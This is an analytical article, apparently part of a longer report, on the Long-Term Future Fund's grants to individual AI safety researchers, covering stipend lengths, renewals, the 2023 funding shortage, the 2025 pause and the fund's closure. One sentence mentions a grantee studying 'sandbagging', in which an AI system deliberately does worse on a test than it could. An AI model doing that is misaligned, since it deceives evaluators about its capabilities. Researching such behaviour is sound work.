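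The autoencoder therefore has to describe each list of activations with only a few features from a large set. This is a bit like describing a chord by naming its notes instead of drawing the sound wave. Researchers don't set the features' meanings in advance, but work them out afterwards by looking at which pieces of text activate each one.

### What the 2023 paper found

In September 2023, Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Smith (under the name Logan Riggs), Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia, a family of small, openly available language models, and tested the resulting features in two main ways.

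One test measured how easy the features were to understand. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and explained what the feature represented. Another model used only this explanation to predict how strongly other text would activate the feature. More accurate predictions gave the feature a higher score. On average, the autoencoder's features scored higher than single neurons, random combinations of neurons, and the combinations found by two standard statistical methods.

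The other test measured whether the features affected the model's behaviour. It used the sentence-completion task that Arthur Conmy also studied, in which a model has to work out whether Mary or John receives the drink. Cunningham and colleagues ran the model on two versions of a sentence with different names, then copied selected features from one run into the other. They could change the model's answer with smaller edits than one of the standard methods required. The test matters because a feature that people can easily describe might still play no part in how the model reaches its answer.

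The results were limited because the rebuilt activations lost some of the information the model used. The Pythia models were also tiny compared with commercial systems, and the scores depended on how well one language model could explain another.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic published its own research on sparse autoencoders, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. Linchuan Zhang, the fund manager who wrote about Smith's grant, called the independent work "quite similar" to it. Zhang did not claim expertise in the field, but had the impression that both groups' research was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability that year.

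A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft of the writeup and strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method, which the independent work did not. Zhang and colleagues published the objection, which Zhang found plausible but "not overwhelmingly convincing". In the comments, a reader said that if the critic worked at Anthropic, the fund should disclose that and discount the criticism substantially. The reply was that the critic did not work there. The fund did not name the critic, so donors could not judge the person's expertise or other possible biases.

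Anthropic's research was "later", as Zhang said, but only by a few weeks, so the two groups must have done most of their work at the same time. The independent paper was therefore not the source of Anthropic's result, and the general finding would probably have become public that autumn without it. But the paper gave outside researchers a second demonstration, on different models.

By 2025, opinion of the method was more mixed. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic still used them later that year in its safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

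### How much credit the stipends deserve

The fund's lists show $100,000 in grants to Smith and Cunningham before the paper appeared, none of it for sparse autoencoders. Both grants that mention sparse autoencoders date from the month after the paper appeared. If the earlier stipends began soon after approval, they would have run out by about April 2023, leaving several months of work on the paper with no listed grant from the fund. A grant to Smith that is missing from the lists might account for some of this gap, and Cunningham's second grant probably paid for some of it retroactively.

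The fund also supported Sharkey in 2020 and gave Ewart $7,929 in October 2023 for six months of part-time research on language models, so four of the five authors received money from it at some point. Sharkey and two other colleagues had already published early results from sparse autoencoders in December 2022, so the idea did not come out of Smith's or Cunningham's stipends. The purposes listed for those stipends do not include computing costs, so someone else presumably paid for at least some of the computing.

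The strongest argument for the fund is that it kept Smith and Cunningham in alignment research long enough to find this project. Neither had proposed it in 2022, and a funder that insisted on their original plans might have prevented it. Zhang also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported to work on sparse autoencoders. If so, part of the benefit was the experience those researchers gained, even if Anthropic would have published its results anyway. But these claims come from the fund itself, which did not publish an estimate of what Smith or Cunningham would have done without the money.

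By 2024 the fund had become stricter about applications in mechanistic interpretability, because other organisations were funding and hiring more people in that field. It attributed this partly to progress by its own grantees, and wanted to encourage work on other safety problems. It described the change as mild to moderate, so a researcher like Smith could still apply, but good results in interpretability counted for slightly less than before.

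### The calendar of a six-month stipend

Someone on a six-month stipend had to show results well before the six months ended. Suppose the money covers January 1 to June 30, and the researcher wants the next payment on July 1. The table uses the 29-day median and 54-day mean decision times, and EA Funds' 2021 estimates of three and a half weeks for a typical payment and six weeks for a slow one.

| Waiting times | Latest date to apply | Days since the stipend began | The same for a one-year stipend |
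|---|---|---|---|
| Median decision, typical payment | May 8 | 127 | 311 |
| Mean decision, typical payment | April 13 | 102 | 286 |
| Mean decision, slow payment | March 27 | 85 | 269 |

Even with the median wait, a researcher has to apply for renewal 70% of the way through a six-month stipend, compared with 85% for a one-year stipend. If writing up the results took two weeks, the research for a May 8 application would have to be finished by April 24, leaving sixteen weeks to do it. Anyone who changed topics as often as Smith would need some of that time to learn the new subject.

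A researcher with savings could apply later and accept a gap in funding. The fund also accepted early applications, but applying early made the problem worse because it left a manager less new work to assess. The delays grew longer after 2023.

### The case against short terms

These deadlines could push researchers towards work whose progress an outsider can see quickly. In four months, someone training autoencoders on a small model can produce scores, graphs and examples, while someone trying to define what it means for an AI system to have a goal may have only notes and a list of failed definitions. Both may have made good progress, but a part-time fund manager can recognise the first researcher's much more easily. The second researcher might then switch to a project with quicker results, even if the original question was more important.

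The effect could build over several renewals. Researchers with visible results would keep getting money, and those on slower projects would change direction or leave. The fund's managers might eventually conclude that experimental work was more productive, partly because their own deadlines had discouraged the alternatives.

Some grant descriptions from 2023 and 2024 include visible outputs. Cunningham was to draft a paper, and Bilal Chughtai's goal was a conference paper. Nathaniel Monson's six-month goals included solving a problem from a published list of open questions in interpretability. Philip Quirke's study grant was for a paper and software. But these descriptions came mostly from the applicants, who may have wanted to produce those outputs anyway, so they don't show that anyone dropped a slower project.

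In 2020, Adam Gleave described two aims: backing long shots and holding renewals to a higher standard. These can conflict when grants are short, because a risky project is less likely than a safe one to have something to show after four months. Gleave later allowed for this when he gave Joe Collman the benefit of the doubt, but an applicant could not count on every manager doing so.

Habryka had almost the opposite worry, that some people would find the fund's grants too undemanding. He explained Alexander Turner's stipend in the report by Bergal and colleagues, saying that paying less than industry helped discourage people who expected little supervision and thought they could get by "without a ton of legible progress". He was explaining the stipend's amount rather than its length, but he evidently saw visible progress as a useful protection against misuse.

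All of this comes from people who made the grants. The fund's reports include no comment from Smith or Cunningham on whether the next application influenced what they worked on, and no comparison of similar researchers on six-month and one-year stipends. The grant dates show that the pressure existed, but its effect on research is a matter of opinion.

### Why the fund might still prefer six months

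Short grants made it cheaper to try out people without a track record. At Smith's rate, $160,000 could support four researchers for six months or two for a year. If one of them proved unsuited to independent research, the fund would lose $40,000 instead of $80,000. Thomas Larsen reasoned similarly about the MATS team working on dishonesty in AI systems. He was excited to give them a chance and see "how they are doing".

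This works only if progress in the first few months helps predict progress in the later ones. An interpretability researcher who has produced no working code after four months may well be struggling. But a theorist with no result by then might be close to one or stuck, and a manager might not be able to tell which. A short trial of the theorist saves money if the work fails, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to continue.

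Renewals could continue for years, as Smith's did, and later ones could be longer. Samuel Brown received $47,074 for six months of alignment research in July 2022, then $82,298 for a year in May 2023. Nicky Pochinkov went from $50,000 for six months to $71,695 for a year. Both received less per month than before, when their annualised rates were about $94,000 and $100,000 respectively. Zhang and colleagues did not explain either change, and money was scarcer by then. Garrett Baker's grants got shorter, from a year in 2022 to three months in 2024.

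Renewal was never guaranteed, despite what Smith's record might suggest. After two related posts in 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, with the details fictionalised to protect the applicants. One was a six-month stipend to continue independent research on AI safety. An applicant in that position might have had a decent project and still lost their income.

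The managers did support some work whose value was hard to see. Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 for six months in July 2023 and $40,000 for another six in April 2024, the second time partly to pursue more speculative ideas. Vanessa Kosoy received a two-year grant for theoretical research, and John Wentworth received a one-year stipend of $200,000 in January 2024 to continue his work on natural abstractions. Both were established researchers by then, so their longer terms are a weaker precedent for someone starting a slow conceptual project. Wentworth also planned to use products to get feedback on his theory, which gave this project a more practical test than his early work on abstraction had.

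Two grants for work other than research suggest that the managers could look beyond recent output. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received a one-year stipend of $71,000 as part of a larger grant. He had released very little over the previous year, but his earlier videos had convinced the managers of his value. Habryka supported a grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites and other services for the field, partly because he thought good work of this kind often helps people in ways that are hard to see. Two other managers doubted that the grant met the fund's bar, but it passed a vote.

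The fund's voting habits probably helped unusual projects too. It leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that strong individual enthusiasm was a better way to find big successes than mild agreement. A researcher with a difficult idea therefore needed only one manager who understood it and had time to argue for it.

The fund's managers could also avoid judging unfinished work by paying for research after it was done. In October 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for a completed theoretical study of Goodhart effects, which arise when optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to what people want. Two months later, Kwa received another $75,000 for six months of new research. But payment afterwards only helps people who can afford to work unpaid until then, which researchers living from one stipend to the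 next usually can't.

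## Scarce money, a pause and closure, May 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2023 the fund had very little money, a problem for researchers who relied on renewing their stipends. That August, Caleb Parikh, posting as calebp, estimated that the managers had enough good applications to spend $1 million a month, but he expected only about $120,000 a month in donations. Giving had declined over the previous year, which he attributed partly to weaker cryptocurrency and technology shares, and Open Philanthropy was replacing its fixed grant with a matching offer.

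### Open Philanthropy's matching offer

For six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Parikh calculated that this would bring in $360,000 a month, leaving unfunded about $640,000 a month of projects that he thought deserved money. With Open Philanthropy's match, another $213,000 a month in donations would fund those projects.

After the FTX collapse, both organisations also wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had been covering all of EA Funds' running costs, and Asya Bergal worked there while chairing the Long-Term Future Fund, so she was to step down as chair. Parikh expected to have trouble replacing her, so the fund might soon be short of managers as well as money.

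Donors used up the match by December 21, more than a month before it was due to end. This took $1.75 million in donations, well over twice the $720,000 Parikh had forecast for the full six months. The worst of the shortage was therefore fairly brief. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote that the score needed for a grant peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the following June. They expected it to vary more than before because the fund now depended more on individual donors.

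### Which stipends a smaller budget would exclude

Linchuan Zhang and Parikh explained in August 2023 what the shortage meant for applicants, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by score and added up their costs from the top, to see how far a given budget would stretch. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each band, and Zhang blended them into fictional examples. These are some of the stipends, each with the smallest budget at which the fund would probably pay for it:

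| Six-month budget | Example | Amount | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year for a computer science theorist with a PhD, in a cheap area, to look for new ways that advanced models fail | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| $1 million | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| $5 million | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $75,000 | $100,000 |
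| $7.5 million | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to move into the theory of agents, after an upskilling grant without substantial results | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 | $80,000 |

The fund had only about $1 million in reserves and firm promises for the next six months, against a target of $5 million, so the master's graduate's chances depended on fundraising. The applicant with the disappointing upskilling grant would have passed the bar used before November 2022 but not the 2023 bar. The second case is the clearest published example of how a shortage of money could end someone's funding even if their work had not got worse.

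All the examples appear at full cost. Zhang and Parikh treated a smaller budget as a reason to make fewer grants, and a $120,000 stipend could receive funding when a $40,000 one did not. They warned that the ranking was rough, since managers scored an application carefully only if it was close to the threshold.

Zhang also described a common borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that excites their mentor but not the fund managers, and whose evidence of ability is above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought a typical applicant of this kind would have just passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed from then until July 2023, when the funding bar rose again.

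In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a similar list of promising applications it had turned down. One was for $25,000 to continue alignment and interpretability research on a language model that plays chess. By June 2024 the fund's bar had dropped, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the same list as examples of grants it would now narrowly accept. Whether the fund supported a project near the threshold could therefore depend on when the researcher applied.

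### More rejections, and some lower rates

The grant totals suggest the fund mostly responded by rejecting more people. The table compares the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues covered with the previous sixteen.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants | 327 | 141 |
| Grants per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
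| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate, excluding rejections at first glance | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Monthly spending and the number of grants per month both fell by over a third. An applicant's chance of getting a grant roughly halved, while the average grant size hardly changed.

That average covers organisations, travel and equipment as well as stipends, so it could hide cuts to researchers' pay. Nine people who received alignment stipends more than once allow a more direct check:

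| Researcher | Earlier annualised rate | Later grant | Later annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Brown | $94,148 | May 2023 | $82,298 |
| Lucius Bushnaq | $72,560 | May 2023 | $96,006 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | $100,000 | October 2023 | $71,695 |
| Logan Smith | $80,000 | October 2023 | $80,000 |
| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | $96,000 | November 2023 | $86,318 |
| David Udell | $100,000 | December 2023 | $80,000 |
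| John Wentworth | $180,000 | January 2024 | $200,000 |
| Garrett Baker | $96,000 | March 2024 | $70,000 |
| Sviatoslav Chalnev | $70,000 | April 2024 | $80,000 |

Bushnaq's later figure assumes that he and Avery Griffin, whose entries have the same description, were paid separately. Smith's assumes that his October grant lasted six months.

Five of the nine took rates 10 to 28% lower, and Udell's $80,000 also had to cover computing. Applicants who knew the fund was short of money may have asked for less, but the amounts requested are unpublished.

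A commenter on the matching announcement, who organised small projects, wanted the fund to cut amounts more. They suggested that it reply to good applications by asking for a version at a third of the cost, and said they would have much preferred 30% of a budget to nothing. calebp answered that managers often adjusted budgets already, but worried about underfunding projects or making offers that applicants would rather refuse but felt unable to, given the funder's power over them. The worry seems particularly reasonable for stipends, because an event organiser can book a smaller room, but a researcher offered a third of their living costs has to find the rest or stop a third of the way through.

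There is less evidence that the fund made its grants shorter. About 60 of the alignment research and training grants from these months have a published length. Around 25 are for six months, 16 for four months and seven for a year. Year-long grants were more common before, at 15 out of about 70. But half of the four-month grants date from March and April 2024, when money was less scarce, and at least five of those eight paid people to continue work from MATS. The programme's calendar probably explains their length better than the shortage of money does.

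### Five stipends, and one that is hard to trace

| Researcher | Date | Amount | Length | Annualised rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cindy Wu | August 2023 | $5,004 | 4 months | $15,012 |
| Gabriel Mukobi | September 2023 | $40,680 | 9 months | $54,240 |
| Chris Mathwin | January 2024 | $28,325 | 6 months | $56,650 |
| Teunis van der Weij | April 2024 | $30,458 | 4 months | $91,374 |
| Oscar Balcells | April 2024 | $40,356 | 4 months | $121,068 |

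Mukobi's is the only one of the five grants with a full explanation. He used the money for tuition during a computer science master's at Stanford, where he did technical research to support AI governance. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions and were unsure how valuable master's degrees were in general. The managers decided by comparing him with MATS graduates who only just merited a grant. Zhang and colleagues reported that the managers thought Mukobi was better than the median graduate at motivating himself and setting his own direction. They also thought a master's student had more social support than an independent researcher, and so a lower risk of mental health problems, though he might get less mentoring on alignment.

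He finished in March 2024 instead of June and did not need all the money. By then he had several new publications and offers from four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to. He said the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs.

Unusually, Wu's stipend required her to spend at least one of the four months on unpaid projects. The managers gave no reason, but they may have wanted to avoid paying for work that already had other funding. Mathwin continued his MATS research into attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words in a text to each other. Van der Weij, also extending a MATS project, studied "sandbagging", in which an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Balcells studied how chat models refuse requests, hoping to make them harder to misuse.

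Felix Hofstätter reportedly received $38,688 for six months of work after MATS, equivalent to $77,376 a year. Zhang and colleagues listed no grant in his name, and none of their anonymous grants is for that amount. Their list also omits Aengus Lynch, although Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension* has a grant to him of about $52,000 in January 2024. Either grant could be among the 18 that the managers had approved but the fund had not paid, or among those left out at the grantee's request.

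Thirteen grantees, who received a total of $529,819, asked to be left out. Another 25 asked to be anonymous. The stated total for the anonymous grants is $790,251, but the 25 entries add up to $1,008,613. Zhang described the anonymous grants as about 10% of the fund's grants, but 25 of 141 is 18%. The largest anonymous grant, $275,000 for an interpretability platform, included computing and contractors, so it is weak evidence about pay.

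Zhang had become slightly less comfortable with anonymity over the year because Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it only because having a publicly known funder could be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed with this change.

### Grants after March 2024

The report by Zhang and colleagues appears to be the last one the fund published. It includes eleven grants dated April 2024, just after its stated period. From then on, the public record is mostly one-line database entries.

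Two of those entries show researchers receiving further grants. Bryce Meyer received $50,000 in August 2023 to build open-source interpretability tools. He received another $90,000 in April 2024 for a year as the main maintainer of TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens*. The same page lists a further $30,000 of "bridge funding" for the library under July 2025 but doesn't name a funder. The money may well have come from elsewhere, since the Long-Term Future Fund was not issuing payments that month.

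Balcells received another grant in July 2024, within about three months of his April one. It gave him and Javier Ferrando about $60,000 to spend four months studying hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* does not give the split. If they shared the money equally, each received the equivalent of $90,000 a year, about a quarter less than Balcells's annualised rate in April.

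The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*, published in November 2024, presents fictionalised borderline cases, which can't be used to count renewals or work out typical rates.

Longterm Wiki lists about 545 grants by the fund, but EA Funds put the total at more than 820, so over a third are missing from the wiki's list. The overall totals don't help much with 2024 and 2025 either. Subtracting the figures for the two periods from January 2022 to March 2024 leaves more than 350 grants and just under $17.5 million, but these cover both the years before 2022 and everything after March 2024. Without another payout report, donors and applicants had no acceptance rate for the fund's last two years and almost no explanations of individual grants.

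Zhang and colleagues did not report a response time, although Bergal and colleagues had a year earlier, so it is impossible to say how long applicants usually waited after April 2023.

### The pause of June and July 2025

EA Funds did announce one delay in advance. It was leaving Effective Ventures and merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and neither charity would process new grants from June 1 to July 31, 2025. Managers could still evaluate applications, as EA Funds explained in the comments under its notice, but due diligence and payments stopped.

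Because of the pause, anyone who applied after May 9 had to wait until at least August 1 for the charities to process a grant. If the managers recommended a grant by June 1, the recipient had to complete due diligence by June 10 to be paid before August.

With the median decision time from 2022 and early 2023 and a typical payment time, a researcher whose six-month stipend ended on July 31 could normally have applied as late as June 8, after 127 days of work. In 2025 they had to apply after 97 days. If they missed the deadline and payment took the usual three and a half weeks from August 1, the money would have arrived around August 25. A researcher whose stipend ended on June 30 would by then have gone eight weeks without income, or about $12,000 at Smith's rate.

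Applying by May 9 did not guarantee a decision before the pause either. The managers would have 23 days from that date, fewer than their earlier median of 29, and EA Funds warned that they probably wouldn't get through every application. They would put urgent and promising ones first, and could tell many of the other applicants how likely a recommendation was. That estimate would help someone decide whether to look for a job, but it was not a promise of funding.

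One applicant received a recommendation on May 31, submitted the documents on June 2 and asked publicly whether the payment would go ahead as usual. EA Funds replied in a private message. Under the published rules, the payment should have gone ahead. The applicant's question suggests that the pause left even people who met both deadlines unsure whether they would be paid.

### Why the managers closed the fund

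The fund still had enough money to continue when its managers decided to stop in August 2026. It had about $3.7 million, which would have lasted more than seven months at its 2023–24 rate of spending. Parikh gave his reasons in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that his colleagues might not share all of them.

He thought the fund was less necessary than in 2017, because other funders now ran large programmes for technical safety research and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together.

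Parikh also doubted that AI safety funding's greatest need was more hours of evaluation. He believed it was short of people who could spot important, neglected ideas and act on them, and that full-time grantmakers rarely developed such judgement because they spent too little time on research or building organisations. Bergal, however, had seen part-time managers miss deadlines. For a researcher about to run out of money, a prompt answer from a less expert manager might have been more useful than an expert's answer a month late.

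His remaining reason, the one most relevant to stipends, was that the grants that caused the charity legal difficulty were often among those that excited him most. The difficult grants included those to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Over time, he found himself narrowing the grants he would consider to suit the charity's operations. He did not explain why grants to individuals were difficult, but the charity's earlier objections to Lauren Lee's proposal and to Wentworth's open-ended research give some idea. He considered the charity's caution reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

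EA Funds could have handed the fund to new managers under the same name. Parikh opposed this because he thought that the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

### What happened to the remaining money

The managers set aside about three-quarters of the balance, or $2.8 million, for existing applications and longtermist projects. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start EA Funds' successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers planned to spend most of the $2.8 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in total, with further rounds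 about every three months.

People with unanswered applications did not have to apply again. The Long-Term Future Fund promised them a decision, and had already given Lightcone Commons a copy of almost every application that the applicant had agreed to share. Individuals were eligible there too, but they now competed with companies and established nonprofits, and the managers did not reserve any of the $2.8 million for stipends.

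Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the fund's contribution so that Habryka's organisation would not appear to profit from the arrangement. A commenter welcomed this but said the more serious conflict was over who got the grants, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin heads the successor full time. When it launched, it had Parikh as an adviser and was recruiting a second full-time grantmaker. EA Funds announced that individuals could apply at any time and that grants would typically be under $150,000. It expected to make few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. Almost all of the old fund's stipends were under $150,000, though Wentworth's last two and Alexander Turner's $220,000 were not.

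It may still suit individual researchers less well. EA Funds argued that AI safety already had many courses, fellowships and upskilling grants, but too few organisations to employ the people they trained. It wanted to fund mainly new projects, including those run by individuals. That would seem to suit someone starting an unusual line of research better than someone seeking a fourth stipend to continue the same work. The announcement doesn't give a standard stipend length, a method for setting amounts or a policy on renewals.

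EA Funds also said it would not promise a response time until it was confident of meeting one, and warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. It acknowledged that applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose a safer job or a PhD. It plans to publish quarterly reports on response times, grants and some of its reasons, and to include private grants in the totals. It promised the first report before the end of 2026.

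## Amounts, durations, renewals and reasons compared across the years

The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports list 206 grants to individuals between 2019 and April 2024 for technical alignment research, or for learning to do it. Any comparison across the years has to start from these single entries. The typical amount hardly changed in that time, but by the end it usually paid for about six months of work instead of a year or more.

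### Which grants the figures include

The count starts from the rule already applied to the November 2019 round: the fund paid a person in their own name for technical work on making AI systems safe. A few narrower choices make the amounts easier to compare:

- Support for degrees and PhDs is out, because tuition and multi-year terms distort the figures. Those grants ranged from $2,305 to $250,000.
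- Grants shared by two or more people are out, such as the $167,480 for the MATS team of four.
- Strategy, forecasting and governance are out, as is money that paid only for equipment, travel, computing, services or course fees.
- Two stipends that reached a named researcher through an organisation are in, and so is John Wentworth's privately funded grant of 2021.

A grant's length counts as known here only if the payout report for its period gives it. The nine months given for Marius Hobbhahn's grant don't count, because they appear only on another fund's website. The EA Funds database runs to 2025, but the figures here end with the last payout report.

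Some purpose lines are too vague to classify with confidence. Daniel O'Connell, for example, received $54,250 to "investigate AI alignment options". Someone else could reasonably add or remove a dozen entries, so small differences between medians mean little.

Leaving out students also leaves out the managers' most explicit published reasoning about how much to pay for a researcher's time. In the May 2021 report from EA Funds, Adam Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would let a badly paid PhD student work two to eight extra productive hours a week, which comes to $50 to $200 per extra hour. He would be very excited to buy a typical junior safety researcher's time at $50 an hour, weakly favour it at $100, and lean against it at $200. No manager published a similar calculation for a full stipend.

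### Amounts and annualised rates

| Reports | Grants | Median amount | Range | Length published | Most common length | Median annualised rate (grants used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | $30,000 | $10,000–$43,000 | 3 (23%) | 1 year | $23,000 (3) |
| 2020 | 8 | $27,500 | $7,700–$100,000 | 1 (13%) | 1 year | $44,668 (1) |
| 2021 | 17 | $33,000 | $2,491–$150,000 | 7 (41%) | 6 months | $60,000 (7) |
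| January 2022 to April 2023 | 102 | $25,000 | $745–$220,000 | 63 (62%) | 6 months | $57,750 (61) |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 66 | $32,326 | $1,000–$200,000 | 55 (83%) | 6 months | $78,400 (52) |

The rates exclude four part-time grants and Vanessa Kosoy's half stipend. The 2019 and 2020 rates are based on four grants in total, which is far too few to show what a typical researcher received.

The median grant fell in 2022, when the fund was growing fastest. Much of the fall came from very small grants. In 2019 the fund had a minimum of $10,000, but 25 of the 102 grants in the 2022–23 report were below that. If grants under $10,000 are left out of every period, the median rises slowly, from $30,000 in 2019 to $35,000 in each of the next three periods and $40,000 in the last.

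None of the 2019 grants reached $100,000, and only one did in each of 2020 and 2021. Nine did in the 2022–23 report, including $209,501 for John Burden to spend two years on the risks of large AI models. In the last period, only Wentworth's grant reached that amount.

### Research, learning and part-time work

The overall medians combine grants to established researchers with grants to people new to the field, so the next table separates the two groups. A grant counts as "learning" if its purpose line mentions study, upskilling or a move into the field, even when the person also planned to do research.

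| Reports | Research grants | Median amount | Median rate (grants used) | Learning grants | Median amount | Median rate (grants used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 30 | $30,000 | $44,668 (7) | 8 | $31,500 | $51,500 (4) |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 67 | $30,000 | $80,000 (36) | 35 | $15,478 | $46,434 (25) |
| May 2023 to April 2024 | 52 | $34,550 | $80,000 (39) | 14 | $20,798 | $60,000 (13) |

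From 2022, people on research stipends typically received much more per month than people who were learning. Anshuman Radhakrishnan's and Chu Chen's upskilling grants, at $110,000 and $96,000 a year, were unusually high. Of the 25 learning grants with a usable rate in the 2022–23 report, ten paid $25,000 a year or less and six paid $96,000 or more. Simon Skade received $35,625 for three months of independent study, while Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of upskilling. Bergal and colleagues give no reason for either amount. Nair's grant was almost certainly not meant to cover full living costs, so some of the lowest rates probably describe contributions rather than stipends.

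The $80,000 median for research in 2022–23 is sensitive to which grants are included. The next rate below the cluster at $80,000 is $60,000, so removing two of the highest-paid grants would lower the median to $70,000. The 2023–24 median is less sensitive because several grants are close to it on both sides.

Only four grants are listed as part-time in their purpose lines. Without adjusting for hours, which none of the entries give, these grants paid between about $16,000 and $83,000 a year. Ross Nordby, for instance, received $40,000 for a year of part-time interpretability research, which would be generous for one day a week but modest for four.

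### A worked example of inflation

Research grants had a median of $30,000 in 2019 and $34,550 in the 2023–24 report, an apparent rise of 15%. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the consumer price index averaged about 255.7 in 2019 and 304.7 in 2023. The 2019 grant in 2023 prices is therefore:

$30,000 × 304.7 ÷ 255.7 ≈ $35,700

After inflation, the typical research grant was about 3% smaller in 2023–24. This comparison is rough because many recipients lived outside the United States, and it measures total grant size rather than monthly pay. If a 2019 grant had to last a year and a later one six months, the later researcher still had far more money per month.

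### How long the grants lasted

Published grant lengths fell quite suddenly after the May 2021 report. All five grants with a published length through that report were for a year or more, while all six in the next two reports were for less than a year, ranging from three months for Gurkenglas to ten for Benedikt Hoeltgen.

There is much more evidence from 2022 onward. Of the grants with a published length, six-month grants made up 23 of 63 in the 2022–23 report and 25 of 55 in the next. Year-long grants fell from 15 (24%) to five (9%).

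Missing lengths could bias the early figures. Only five of the 27 grants up to May 2021 have a stated length, and a fund manager may have been more likely to state the length of a year-long grant than of one lasting a few months. Some of the $10,000 grants from 2019 can't have covered a full year's living costs in most places.

### How many people came back

At least 23 of the 143 named recipients received more than one of the 206 grants. Wentworth received five and Alexander Turner four. Joe Collman, Logan Smith and Max Kaufmann received three each, and the other 18 people received two. The median gap between a recipient's consecutive grants was ten months, and 18 of the 31 gaps were between eight and fifteen months.

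For 16 repeat grants, the length of the researcher's earlier grant was published, so we can estimate when the money ran out. In 12 of these cases, the fund's managers approved the next grant after that date, typically about four months later. Nicky Pochinkov's two grants, for example, were thirteen months apart, although the first covered only six months.

Some researchers had other funders, savings or jobs to support them between grants. A stipend may also have started a month or two after the decision, but a late start would not close most of the gaps. Returning researchers usually seem to have received a series of grants with breaks between them.

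The true number of renewals must be higher than 31, for several reasons:

- Anonymous recipients hold 32 of the 206 grants, and some of them may have had earlier ones.
- Across the three reports from December 2021 onwards, 67 grantees of all kinds asked for no public report at all.
- Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin each appear once in this count, because their earlier grants were shared.
- Turner's 2022 grant has no row of its own in the list, so it is missing too.
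- Anyone first funded in early 2024 had almost no time to return before the payout reports ended.

Other funders also supported some of the work later. Joseph Bloom has only one grant on the lists, but Thomas Larsen noted in the report by Bergal and colleagues that Bloom had since received more funding. The lists therefore don't distinguish a researcher whose work attracted a larger funder or an employer from one who gave up.

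These figures don't give a renewal rate, which would have helped someone deciding whether to leave a job for a six-month stipend. The 23 repeat recipients are 16% of the named people, but the fund never published how many of the others applied again. The renewal rate would be 92% if 25 people had reapplied in total, and 33% if 70 had.

### The reasons managers gave

Nearly every grant counted here up to the end of 2021 has some published explanation. After that, only three of the 102 grants in one report and one of the 66 in the next have a full writeup. The mix of reasons can therefore be compared fairly well for 2019 to 2021, but for later years it has to be guessed mainly from the line stating each grant's purpose.

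References were the most common kind of evidence at first, appearing in eight of the 13 explanations from 2019 and six of the eight from 2020. Vincent Luczkow, who received $10,000 in April 2020 for research on limiting an AI system's side effects, had little work to show. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Gleave relied on Luczkow's referees and his admission to Mila, a leading AI institute in Montreal.

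Named mentors became more important by 2021, when they featured in six of the 17 cases, compared with two of the 13 in 2019. In April 2020, for example, Sofia Jativa Vega received $7,700 to work with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, on how an AI system could infer what people want from their behaviour. Oliver Habryka had many disagreements with Armstrong's research agenda but trusted his judgement, and Armstrong was very excited about working with her. Relying on a mentor's judgement makes a newcomer easier to assess, but it also gives much of the decision to someone who wants a collaborator.

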